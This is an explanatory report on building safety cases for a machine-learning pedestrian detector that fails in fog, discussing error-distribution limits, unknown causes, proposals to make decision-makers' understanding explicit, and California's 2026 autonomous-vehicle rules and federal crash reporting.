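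### A safety case with an uncertain cause

A safety case for the taxi has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, even if the team can't explain why the detector fails. Burton expresses the basic claim as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

For every input $i$ that satisfies the assumptions $A$, the machine-learning system's output $M_S(i)$ must satisfy the guarantees $G$. For the fog team, $A$ could be "visibility is above 150 metres" and $G$ "the detector finds every pedestrian within 30 metres". Nobody can prove this for all camera images, so Burton, following ISO 21448, accepts a system if the guarantee holds with at least a chosen probability.

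The probability that a detector meets its guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose the detector breaks its guarantee in 5 per cent of foggy inputs and 0.1 per cent of clear ones, and 1 per cent of inputs are foggy. The guarantee then holds for 99.85 per cent of inputs, which would satisfy a requirement of 99.8 per cent despite the poor result in fog. A safety case can therefore also limit how errors are distributed. Burton's examples of such limits include a maximum number of errors in a row and equal error rates across classes of input.

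He also argues that test results alone will usually not be enough. Failures of learned models cluster under certain conditions, so a team that doesn't understand the causes can't be sure that its tests included those conditions. This matters more the lower the failure rate the team wants to demonstrate. For many applications, he expects that developers can make a convincing argument only if they narrow the range of scenarios or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

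A restriction can compensate for not knowing the cause of a failure only if it works under every explanation the team hasn't ruled out. If low contrast causes the misses, keeping the cars out of fog prevents them. If moisture on the lens causes them, the detector could also fail on a clear, damp morning, when the restriction wouldn't apply. In the safety case, the team should therefore list the remaining explanations, say which of them the restriction covers, and name the observations that would force the company to reconsider. The team also has to explain why earlier tests missed the problem. Waymo validated a fix for its school-bus violations, but the violations continued, which is a reason to doubt the validation. Koopman calls the repeated violations a collapse of Waymo's safety argument, which goes too far for the whole service, given its crash record.

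### Making understanding part of the decision

A person can sign a long safety case without understanding the weakness. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose two records. The first explains why the organisation's understanding is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications it relies on and why they are close enough to the truth. The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker, who must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must state what they don't understand and whether it matters.

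As a simple test of prediction, the fog team could ask the manager who approves the release to estimate, before seeing the results, how often the detector will miss a dark coat at a visibility of 125 metres. An estimate far from the measured rate would suggest that the manager doesn't understand the boundary well enough to set a limit.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so we don't know whether someone could pass with well-prepared answers and no real understanding.

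Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the position that understanding will always be partial, and sets six conditions for relying on it responsibly. The paper is about software security, but the conditions fit the foggy crossing well:

| Condition | Foggy crossing |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The cars drive only when visibility is above 150 metres. This assumes that they measure visibility correctly. |
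| Inspectable evidence | Recordings, test results and software versions that a colleague can check |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepts the remaining risk. |
| Visible unknowns | Nobody has tested rain or street lighting. Moisture on the lens is still a possible cause. |
| Ability to act | Staff can stop the cars when visibility drops. |
| Maintenance over time | A new camera or detector reopens the decision. |

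Much of this resembles a good hazard record. The main addition is that someone has to name the unknowns, accept them, and review them when the system changes. Dykstra's argument is conceptual, and no study has shown that either proposal leads to safer decisions.

### What regulators can demand

California, unlike the federal government, requires permits for driverless cars. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, manufacturers must submit "a structured safety case" covering hardware, software and operations (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). They must also test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one.

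Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is, by itself, weak evidence that a fleet is safer than average drivers. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet no safer than average drivers would do this about 83 per cent of the time. The fleet might also encounter very little fog over that distance. Most of the evidence about known weaknesses therefore has to come from the safety case.

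California can also tailor restrictions to a particular weakness. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes powers to limit a fleet's size, locations or speed, or its operation in certain weather. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, which could help in a flood. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour before anyone is hurt.

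Federal crash reporting is less useful for judging a weakness. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. Koopman's rule would also require data on how many times cars encounter each situation, which even Waymo doesn't publish.
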